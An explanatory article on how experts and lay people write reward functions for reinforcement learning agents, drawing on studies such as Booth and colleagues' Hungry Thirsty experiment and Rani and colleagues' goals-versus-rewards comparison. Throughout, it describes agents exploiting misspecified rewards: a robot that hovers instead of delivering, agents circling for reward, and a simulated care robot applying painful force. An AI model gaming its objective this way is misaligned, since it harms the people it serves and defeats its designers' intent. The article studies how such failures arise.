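# Reward functions written by non-experts: can lay users specify what a robot or agent should do?

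## What a user does when specifying a task with a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, action or change of situation an agent encounters. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to make the total of these numbers as large as it can. Nobody tells the agent which actions are correct. It learns only from the numbers, so whoever writes the reward function largely determines what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, leaves that job to "the user". In practice the user has nearly always been a specialist, and whether anyone else could write a reward function depends a good deal on what the work involves.

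A household robot that fetches coffee is always in some *state*, which includes where it stands, whether it holds a cup and where the person is sitting. In each state it picks an *action*, such as rolling forward, waiting or handing over the cup. The robot learns a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action the state changes and the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, zero or negative. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Researchers describe such a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the transitions (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

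The agent does not aim for a high reward at any particular step. It maximizes the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 adds about 0.60 to the return if it arrives ten steps from now and about 0.08 if it arrives fifty steps from now. When outcomes are random, the agent maximizes the average return. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is twenty when γ = 0.95. If no step pays more than some maximum r, the return cannot exceed r/(1 − γ), even if the run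 never ends.

### A robot that never delivers

Suppose the user gives the robot +10 for delivering the coffee, which ends the task. To help it along, the user adds +1 for every step the robot spends near the person. This looks fine because the reward for delivery is much larger than the reward for each step.

The robot arrives with the cup. If it hands the cup over at once, its return is 10 and the run is finished. If it hovers beside the chair forever, its return is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Could it hover for a bit and then deliver? After k steps of hovering, the return from handing over is 20 − 10 × 0.95ᵏ, and that number only ever goes up:

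| Steps of hovering before delivery | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 19.2 |
| never delivers | 20.0 |

Handing over the cup never earns more reward than waiting one more step, so a robot that has learned its task perfectly keeps waiting while the coffee goes cold. An objective is called *misspecified* when the behaviour that best satisfies it is not the behaviour the user intended.

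The user's mistake was probably to treat the rewards as marks for single moments, with a good mark for being near and an excellent one for delivering. Those marks are in the right order. But the agent adds rewards up, and the big reward also ends the run, so a robot that collects it loses every small reward that would have followed.

Raising the delivery reward above 20 fixes the robot's behavior, but that threshold comes from the discount factor γ, not from anything about coffee. If γ is 0.99, hovering is worth 100, so a delivery reward of 21 is too low. If γ is 0.9, hovering is worth exactly 10, the same as the user's original delivery reward. A user who sees the two rewards but not the discount factor cannot work out what the robot will do.

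### Four jobs for the user

A user who writes a reward function has to choose what to measure, choose the numbers, predict the resulting behaviour, and find the fault when that behaviour is wrong. An interface that helps with one of these tasks can leave the others just as hard.

Choosing what to measure is hard because the agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Many of these have no obvious sensor. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure that non-experts could follow: list the objectives, keep asking why each one matters until there is no further reason to give, then find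 something measurable for each. For example, the reason to avoid traffic is to save time, which the car can record as trip duration in seconds. Driving smoothly matters because it reduces passenger discomfort, for which the user has to accept a stand-in such as a satisfaction rating.

A robot can score well on a reward function that measures the wrong thing and still cause harm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that write rewards automatically, describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot did well on the simulator's built-in reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

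The user must also choose the numbers, which means deciding, for example, how many seconds of delay are as bad as one hard brake. People make such trade-offs all day without stating a rate. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change the robot's behavior, since, as Shi and Knox note, only the proportions between the weights matter. The coffee robot hovers when delivery earns 20 and hovering earns 2 per step, just as it did with 10 and 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step does change its behavior, though it looks just as harmless. The robot now hands over the cup, because hovering earns a reward of 0 and delivery earns 9.

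To predict the behaviour, a user has to work out mentally what the learning algorithm finds through a great deal of computation. Roy attributes the difficulty to how rewards accumulate over time, the effect of discounting, and competition between the parts of a reward. The coffee example involves one short sum, but a real kitchen has thousands of states, and usually the only way to find out what behaviour a reward produces is to train an agent on it and watch.

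Watching a trained agent is not always a reliable way to judge whether it has completed its task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test in which two of its authors rated video clips of agents for task completion. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 on simple tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid robot tasks. Success in those tasks depends on things like contact force or exact speed, which are hard to see in a video. The study is tiny, but both raters were experts who knew the tasks, and a lay user is unlikely to see more.

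After noticing a fault, the user still has to work out which number caused it. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for this, including whether the reward function ranks two trajectories the way people would, whether some outcome is missing, and whether the same outcome counts twice. They applied the checks to reward functions from 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Most of these reward functions, which professionals had written, failed tests belonging to the first three checks, and on some of those tests all of them failed.

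### Table, weights and code

The user can write a reward function down in several ways, and three are common.

A table of scores is the simplest to look at. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave one to people who were mostly strangers to AI. It pairs facts about the current state with actions, and the user types a score into a cell: 50 points, for example, if the robot takes the action "exit the task" while it is true that the robot is holding the suitcase. The reward at each step is the sum of the scores for that action over all the facts that are true at the time. The coffee robot's reward would look like this, assuming that the robot can only hand over the cup when it is beside the person:

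| Fact | move | wait | hand over the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot is near the person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| robot is holding the cup | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Weights on features suit tasks where the quantities come in degrees. A *feature* is a measured quantity, such as distance to a person or trip time, and its *weight* is the number that sets how much it counts. The reward is the weighted sum, R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with one weight w for each feature x. The interface can be as simple as a row of sliders. A user who moves the sliders sets only the weights. Someone else has already chosen the features, and if they left out contact force, the user cannot add it with the sliders.

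Program code can express any rule at all:

```python
def reward(state, action):
    if action == "hand over the cup":
        return 10
    if state.distance_to_person < 1.0:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The 1.0 in this function defines "near" as "within one metre". In the table, whoever defined the fact made that decision. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, rewards are usually Python functions like this one, and most of those functions are weighted sums. The robot hovers under all three versions, and none of the versions displays the return.

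### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

The user had a good reason to add the +1. A reward given only for success, called a *sparse* reward, is easy to write but hard to learn from. A robot that starts out moving more or less at random may take a very long time to hand anyone a cup, and until then it receives zero reward at every step and learns nothing. A *dense* reward also gives rewards or penalties along the way. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning.

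Shaping can change which behaviour is best, as it did with the coffee. Roy recounts a classic case in which an agent is given a small reward for each move towards its destination and learns to run in circles, because part of every lap is rewarded as progress. Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers. One paper penalized changing lanes, which would discourage the car from moving over to give room to an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues also warn that a designer may be pleased that shaping makes the agent learn faster and not notice that it has lowered the best performance the agent can achieve.

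*Potential-based shaping*, introduced in 1999, is a safe way to add such a bonus. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount. This provably leaves the best policies unchanged. If the coffee robot's discount is 0.95 and the potential is 1 near the person and 0 elsewhere, arriving adds 0.95 to the reward, leaving subtracts 1, and each further step of hovering subtracts 0.05. Over an endless wait, the discounted deductions for hovering total exactly 0.95 and cancel the bonus for arriving, so the robot gains nothing by hovering and delivers the coffee.

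The fix takes little effort, but to encourage the robot to go near the person, the user has to enter a small penalty for staying near them. Anyone without training seems very unlikely to think of this on their own.

### Can a reward express what the user wants?

Specifying a task with a reward function assumes some version of Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If the hypothesis is false, some users will fail because no reward function can express what they want.

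*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists the five conditions by name. Completeness means that the user can compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equal. Transitivity means that a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles does not reverse the choice between them. Continuity means that no outcome is so terrible that the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit. Temporal γ-indifference roughly means that putting one more step in front of two futures has no effect except to shrink the difference between them by the factor γ.

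Ordinary people's wishes do not always satisfy these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can only encode goals whose values are comparable and commensurable. For example, a parent may hold that no amount of coffee makes up for any risk to the baby. This preference violates continuity, so no reward function represents it exactly, although a very large penalty may come close enough in practice.

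The hypothesis is also trivially true in one sense. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that any fixed policy without randomness or memory can be specified by a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the intended action and −1 otherwise. But a user who could write that reward would already know the right action in every state and wouldn't need a learning agent to find it. For household tasks, then, a suitable reward function will usually exist, but lay users have trouble finding it.

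### How the job went to experts

People usually find a reward function that works by trial and error. They propose a reward, train an agent, look at its behaviour, and revise the reward until the behaviour is right. Researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Each revision requires another training run. For detailed simulations of human muscles and bones, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) puts the time for a single change at 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. A lay user is unlikely to wait up to three days to find out that one number in the reward was wrong.

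There is little written guidance on designing reward functions. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in the standard textbook on how to design a reward when no performance measure is available. People who became good at it mostly learned by making many mistakes, with ample computing power to keep trying. Surveys of practice show that even experts have a mixed record.

For everyone else, researchers looked for signals that people give more naturally: demonstrations of the task, corrections, praise and blame, or a choice between two examples of behaviour. An algorithm then infers what the person wants, so the user doesn't have to specify numbers. But Rani and colleagues point out that the person also has less control over how the system interprets the signal. With a reward function, the agent receives exactly the number the user typed.

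Oddly, little of this history rested on tests with lay users. Knox and colleagues suggest that reward design is especially hard for people without experience, but they label this view anecdotal. As late as 2025, Rani and colleagues knew of no study that had compared how easily non-experts express an objective as rewards and as goals.

### Two questionnaires

Studies that test such an interface with people measure the number of correct answers and the time taken, and often add one or both of two standard questionnaires.

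NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, measures perceived workload. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings, and a lower score is better because it means less perceived workload. The rating scale varies between studies (Rani and colleagues used 0 to 20), so their raw scores may not be comparable.

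The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a questionnaire that scores a system from 0 to 100. In *SUS*, a retrospective, Brooke recalls making it in the mid-1980s at the computer company DEC, where each test session left only a few minutes for questions. People mark their agreement with ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, from 1 to 5. A favourable statement contributes the mark minus 1, an unfavourable one contributes 5 minus the mark, and the total is multiplied by 2.5. Marking 3 for every statement gives a score of 50. The score is not a percentage, and the average across 500 products is 68, according to the usability firm MeasuringU.

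Brooke divides usability into whether people achieve their goals, how much effort they spend, and how they feel about the system. SUS addresses only the last of these. It was also not meant to diagnose what is wrong with a system, and DEC used video tapes for that. A user could give a score table 90 points on SUS, report almost no workload, and still have programmed the robot that hovers. This kind of software can get high scores. In *RoboPlayground* (2026), 26 people tried three interfaces for writing robot tasks, and the highest-rated interface averaged 83.4 on SUS.

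## How experts fared with a reward function of four numbers

To tell whether a lay user's reward function produces the wrong behaviour because the user lacks training, we need to know how well trained people do at similar work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning one hour to write a reward function of four numbers for a small task. About half submitted one that fails in the hardest version of the task. The study had no lay participants, but it provides a benchmark for them, and a lay user whose reward function also fails there has not done unusually badly.

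### An agent that must drink before it can eat

The task takes place in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step the agent moves one cell, eats, or drinks. A run lasts 200 steps, and the goal is for the agent to spend as many of them as possible not hungry.

Each meal keeps the agent fed for only one step, so it has to keep eating. It can eat only at the food, and only while it is not thirsty. It can drink only at the water, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and goes back to the water.

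The reward depends on just two facts, whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers cover everything. A correct set follows directly from the goal:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | 0 | 0 |
| **Not hungry** | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers and no discounting, the return is the number of steps on which the agent was fed. Booth and colleagues write a table like this as a list, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The correct reward above is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1].

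This spares the user a good deal of work, because someone else has already chosen what to measure and the goal is a simple count. The user still has to choose the four numbers and predict what an agent will do with them.

### Thirty people and one hour

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people at four US research universities. To qualify, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. They were 17 PhD students, five research master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call them experts, which is fair given their training, but 29 of the 30 were students.

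Each participant worked in a Jupyter notebook, an interactive page for running code. They chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, including the discount factor, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes and occasionally asked what they were trying to do. During training, the notebook plotted how long the agent stayed fed, so participants could see whether the reward was working. Five minutes before the hour was up, they submitted their best combination. They received $40, and another $10 if the agent trained from their submission finished in the top ten.

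The food and water moved to random corners every time a participant trained a new agent. There were 12 possible layouts, and participants had to write one reward function that worked in all of them.

Booth and colleagues tested each participant's reward with *value iteration*, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the world. Training an agent on the reward is a poor test, because a bad result may be due to the learning algorithm. Value iteration starts with a guess at the return available from each state. It then updates every guess to the reward for the next step plus the discounted guesses for the states that can follow, and repeats this until the guesses stop changing. They ran it once with the correct reward and a discount factor of 0.99, and once with the participant's own reward and discount factor. Each resulting policy played 100 runs. If both policies kept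 the agent fed for the same number of steps, the reward counted as valid in that layout.

### Valid when the food is near

Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when the food and water were on adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were on opposite corners.

The first 12 participants had a 6×6 grid, where the food can be 16 steps from the water. They struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid, where the distance is never more than nine steps. In the hardest layout, eight of the 12 rewards for the larger grid failed, and eight of the 18 for the smaller grid still failed.

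A reward function that works in some layouts and fails in others is hard to check by watching the agent. Participants tried about four reward functions on average, and each new agent got a random layout, so a faulty reward function could easily be tested only in layouts where it worked. Booth and colleagues see this pattern as support for *inverse reward design*, a method that treats the user's numbers as evidence of what they want rather than a definitive statement of it.

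### Why P25's agent stays at the water

One participant, known as P25, submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1.0 |

P25 explained the choice aloud. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got the maximum reward, and being both was worst, so it got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed better than being thirsty but not hungry, so P25 gave the first 0.3 and the second −0.35. This is a reasonable ranking of the four situations, but Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

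Rough arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows why. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry and is thirsty on about one step in ten, so it earns about 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.17 a step.

Now suppose the agent goes for food nine steps away and turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. Its chance of reaching the food before that happens is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Averaged over many trips, it spends about 6.1 steps walking out at 0.3 each, 3.9 steps eating at 1.0 each, and 6.1 steps walking back thirsty at −1.0 each. The reward for a trip is therefore

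0.3 × 6.1 + 1.0 × 3.9 − 1.0 × 6.1 ≈ −0.4

A trip takes about 17 steps, including one for the drink, so the agent averages a reward of about −0.02 per step. It gets more reward by staying where it is and never eating.

The same estimate works for other distances and other reward functions. The table includes [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which another participant, P23, submitted. All figures are approximate rewards per step, ignoring discounting.

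| Reward | Stay at the water | Fetch food 3 steps away | Fetch food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.17 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The estimate for P23 matches the paper's finding that the reward was valid on adjacent corners and invalid on opposite ones. The estimate for P25 suggests the agent would still fetch food from three steps away. If P25 trained the agent in a layout like that, it may have looked fine.

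Two of P25's numbers cause the problem. The 0.3 is a small reward that the agent can collect indefinitely, and the −1.0 heavily penalizes the walk back to the water, which every agent that eats has to make eventually. Some participants noticed these problems. P5 realized that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward function P23 submitted still gives 0.5 for that state.

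### Scoring each state by how good it is

Booth and colleagues summarized every statement in the transcripts and sorted the 990 summaries into themes to find out how participants had reasoned. Most participants (83%) had reasoned like P25, ranking the states by how good each one is and assigning numbers in that order. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. Booth and colleagues consider this way of reasoning the main cause of the invalid rewards.

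This is the same mistake as the one behind the coffee robot that never delivers, but here experts made it. Anyone who has taken a course in reinforcement learning has seen the formula for the return, yet most of these experts did not use it when they chose their numbers.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The paper doesn't report how often people who ranked the states wrote valid rewards, compared with everyone else. At least nine of them did so in the hardest layout, since 14 rewards were valid there and only five people did not rank the states. People may also think about accumulation without saying so, even when asked to think aloud.

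Designers who rank the states by how pleasant they are can also miss rewards that work well. Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced Hungry Thirsty in 2009, in a version that runs without end. The best reward they found was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives twice as much for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. A designer ranking by pleasantness would give more for being fed and not thirsty.

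The word "reward" may be partly to blame. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture that discusses P25's reward, Knox asks whether the word is harming reward design. In everyday speech, people give a reward for something good that has just happened, which is very close to how P25 chose the numbers.

Knox advises choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If an agent has to reach a goal quickly and gets −1 for every step until it arrives, the return is minus the time taken, and maximizing it means arriving as soon as possible. The correct reward for Hungry Thirsty also has a meaningful sum, the number of steps on which the agent was fed, whereas the sum of P25's rewards has no recognizable meaning.

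### Shaping and overfitting

Almost everyone in the study (97%) shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that 10 of 11 participants still chose dense rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad.

All but two of the 30 experts tried more than one reward function. Half of them could name a fault at least once before making a change. Others were closer to guessing. P28, for example, reasoned through three of the numbers and gave the last "some arbitrary small value".

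Adjusting a reward until the agent does well also risks what Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. A reward is overfitted if it does better than some alternative reward with one algorithm and set of settings, but worse than that alternative across the range of algorithms and settings that someone might use. The designer thinks the reward describes the task well, but its numbers just suit that one algorithm and its settings.

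Booth and colleagues built 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values and dropping combinations that were obviously wrong. They trained ten agents on each reward function, counted the training steps on which the agents were fed, and ranked the reward functions by this count. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

The two rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 when they agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on which of two rewards was better about 53.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates,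 gave a tau of 0.11.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms in pairs, using 107 rewards that participants had written during their sessions and that were valid in easy layouts. Five of the six comparisons gave a tau between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25.

The same reward could produce very different results depending on the discount factor or the algorithm. With [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1], agents were fed on roughly 94,000 steps over 2,000 training runs when the discount factor was 0.8, but on only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], one algorithm kept its agents fed for about 232,000 steps over 5,000 runs and another for 107 steps in total. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1].

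These counts cover all of training, so a reward that makes an agent learn slowly scores badly even if it describes the task correctly. A low tau therefore means that a reward's success with one algorithm is poor evidence that it will succeed with another, not that its meaning changes between algorithms.

To test whether participants had overfit their rewards, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), with at least one of the algorithms, a reward that the participant had tried and passed over clearly beat the one they submitted. P20 was the worst case. With one algorithm, a reward P20 had discarded kept the agent fed on about 138,000 steps over 5,000 training runs, while the submitted reward kept it fed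 on about 1,000.

The 68% is weaker evidence than the 47%. "Clearly beat" meant a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs, an average of four steps per 200-step run, and a submitted reward counted as beaten if it lost with any one of three algorithms. The test also ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen, and the submitted reward may have been the better of the two with that algorithm.

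Overfitting may matter less at first for a lay user with a finished product, because the manufacturer has fixed the algorithm and its settings. But if the manufacturer later updates the learning software, a reward function that used to work might stop working, and the user would not know why.

Booth and colleagues suggest that practitioners define one reward to state the real goal and a separate one to help the agent learn. This is sound advice for researchers, but a lay user would have to get two sets of numbers right unless the software handled the second.

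### Trial and error in professional work

The study covers one small domain with a goal that is easy to count. Whether trained people do better or worse elsewhere is hard to tell from it, though many real tasks also lack a clear measure of success, which can only make the job harder. An hour is also short, and students are not seasoned engineers. (The domain has remained useful all the same: *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reuses it, along with these participants' rewards, to test help for designers.)

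Professionals with more time apparently use the same method, trial and error. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from company research divisions and universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent one. Eighteen had judged a reward by watching the trained agent, while only two had scored example trajectories. Seven reported that an agent had exploited a loophole in their reward.

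Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published papers on autonomous driving how they had designed their reward functions. All eight teams that answered had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error.

Trial and error catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that designers had noticed agents exploiting loopholes and tuned the reward functions to stop it. Trial and error is much worse at catching mistakes that don't show up in the trained agent's behaviour. For nine of the reward functions, the researchers could calculate the undiscounted return for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car.

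This again happens because rewards add up. Suppose a car gets +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive with four good stretches and a crash scores +3, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

The other two reward functions ranked the crash only slightly below staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to earn more than staying parked, and compared that rate with rough estimates for American drivers. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still earn more for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety is a fair standard for all but one of the nine, which was for a racing game.

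### Lay people who hand out rewards live

People without training make a similar mistake when they give an agent numbers directly. The evidence comes from a different task, in which a person rewards or punishes the agent as it acts instead of writing a rule in advance.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze. One key gave a reward of +1 and another gave −1, though the trainers did not know the numbers. The software learned to predict each trainer's feedback for every state and action, and the robot used these predictions as its reward function.

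Two-thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment. In 35 of 42 cases (83%), the resulting reward function contained what Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*, a loop that the robot could repeat indefinitely, gaining more reward than punishment each time. Reaching the water ended the run, so a robot with a discount factor of 1 would keep circling if it could and, like the coffee robot, never finish the job. In training, robots did worse as the discount factor rose. They did best at 0, where the robot considers only the next reward and so treats each one as feedback on a single action. This works, but the trainer has to supervise every move.

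Some trainers tried to adapt. One said that the robot hardly responded to rewards and that only punishment worked. Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

Knox and Stone also tried a remedy that required nothing from the trainer. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and continued, so reaching the goal no longer ended its rewards. With that change, robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Those with a high discount factor also learned more about the goal itself. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 successfully trained robots could find the water from any of ten cells off their usual route, and nine of the 19 could still find it when something blocked the way. But in a further experiment, the trainers' generosity caused problems again with an algorithm that updates its estimates mainly for nearby states, as many algorithms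 for larger tasks do.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues proposed in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people give rewards like this because they use them to send a message. Someone who gives a dog a treat means "yes, that was right", and expects the dog to understand it that way rather than look for ways to get more treats.

Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a garden path into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each person saw every possible move once, each time by a different dog, and responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of the 39 people gave feedback containing at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit. The researchers identified these loops partly from the participants' own judgements of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like, so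 the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary conversion of shocks into numbers.

Most participants fell into two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, and 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Much like P25, the second group scored each place by whether it was a good place to be. Most of them had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned getting the dog into the house when they described the goal beforehand.

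A later experiment with 180 new participants tested whether people would correct their feedback once they saw a dog exploiting their rewards. Some taught dogs that maximized reward, and others taught dogs that treated feedback as a hint about the correct behaviour. A computer simulation had already shown that suitable feedback could teach either kind of dog. The participants taught the hint-reading dogs the whole task. The reward-maximizing dogs learned to stay on the path, but they collected treats there instead of going into the house. Their teachers reduced the rewards for the intermediate steps no more than the other teachers did.

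People do give somewhat less reward when a dog behaves well. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues used a dog scripted to perform perfectly for seven days in a row. Participants gradually rewarded it less, until the longest loop through the garden no longer earned a clearly positive total reward. Even then, they kept rewarding the steps along the way.

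## How lay people fared with score tables and with goals

The dog trainers gave out rewards one move at a time. Rani and colleagues asked members of the public to write the whole reward function in advance, and compared this with the simpler method of writing a *goal*, a list of facts that must be true at the end, with no numbers attached. The researchers expected people to find goals easier to write and understand. In the main study, 47% of the reward functions were correct, but only 18% of the goals were. After two follow-ups, Rani and colleagues concluded that lay people are about equally good at both.

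### Correct, underspecified and overspecified objectives

To compare the two methods, Rani and colleagues call either a goal or a reward function an *objective* and judge it by the behaviour it leads to. A robot with a goal takes the shortest sequence of actions that makes every fact on the list true, while a robot with a reward function takes the actions with the highest return. Either behaviour is an *optimal solution* for the objective.

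The *specification problem* starts from a domain (the facts, the actions, what each action changes, and the starting state) and a target trajectory. The task is to find an objective for which at least one optimal solution produces that trajectory. Such an objective is correctly specified, and any other is misspecified.

Suppose that in the target trajectory a robot walks to a suitcase, carries it to the front door and puts it down. The goal "the suitcase is on the floor by the door" is correct, because there is no shorter way to achieve it. The goal "the robot is by the door" is misspecified, because the robot would walk straight to the door without the suitcase.

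In the *prediction problem*, a person is given a domain, an objective and a trajectory, and has to decide whether the trajectory comes from an optimal solution. For example, if the goal is to have the suitcase on the floor by the door, and a video shows the robot first carrying it twice around the table, the answer is no, because the robot could have finished in fewer steps.

An objective is *underspecified* if trajectories other than the target are also optimal under it. Suppose a table stands in the robot's way, and the robot can pass it on the left or the right in the same number of steps. The suitcase goal allows both routes, even if the target trajectory went left. No list of final facts can rule out the right-hand route, since both routes end in the same state. A score table can rule it out by giving a small penalty for every action the robot takes while it is to the right of the obstacle.

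An objective is *overspecified* if it is correct and not underspecified, but a smaller one would have worked as well. The size of a goal is its number of facts, and the size of a score table is its number of nonzero cells. If there is only one route to the door, adding "the robot's gripper is empty" makes the suitcase goal overspecified, because the gripper is already empty once the suitcase is on the floor.

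Rani and colleagues consider underspecification more dangerous than overspecification, because the robot may choose a permitted behaviour that the user never had in mind. Overspecification can keep the robot from finding a better solution than the user's own.

### Four small studies

The participants worked in three domains: a robot moving a suitcase around a workspace, a robot stacking blocks on a table, and a self-driving car that picks up and drops off a passenger and has to charge its battery to complete the trip. The survey called goals "facts" and rewards "scores". Each domain has six or seven facts and four or five actions, including one that ends the task, so a score table has roughly 24 to 35 cells. Before using each method, participants watched a demonstration. The one for rewards showed the scores from the table adding up as the robot acted.

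In the main study, 15 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, watched a video of the robot in each domain. For each video, they had to write both a goal and a score table that would produce the behaviour they had seen. The order of the two methods varied, and the study collected 45 goals and 45 score tables.

The results surprised Rani and colleagues, so they ran two variants. Five people saw new videos with animations that showed when a fact stopped being true. Another 15 worked only on the suitcase task, with a simpler score table that gave points for each fact regardless of the action. A separate group of 15 did the prediction task, in which they saw a correct goal or score table and chose which of three videos matched it.

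| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards | Seconds per goal | Seconds per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | 82 | 149 |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 93 | 167 |
| Scores without actions | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 84 | 120 |
| Prediction | 15 | 42 of 45 (93%) | 41 of 45 (91%) | 83 | 91 |

Of the 15 people in the main study, five had taken a course in AI and three described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, so not all of them were complete beginners. The paper doesn't report results separately for those who knew more about AI.

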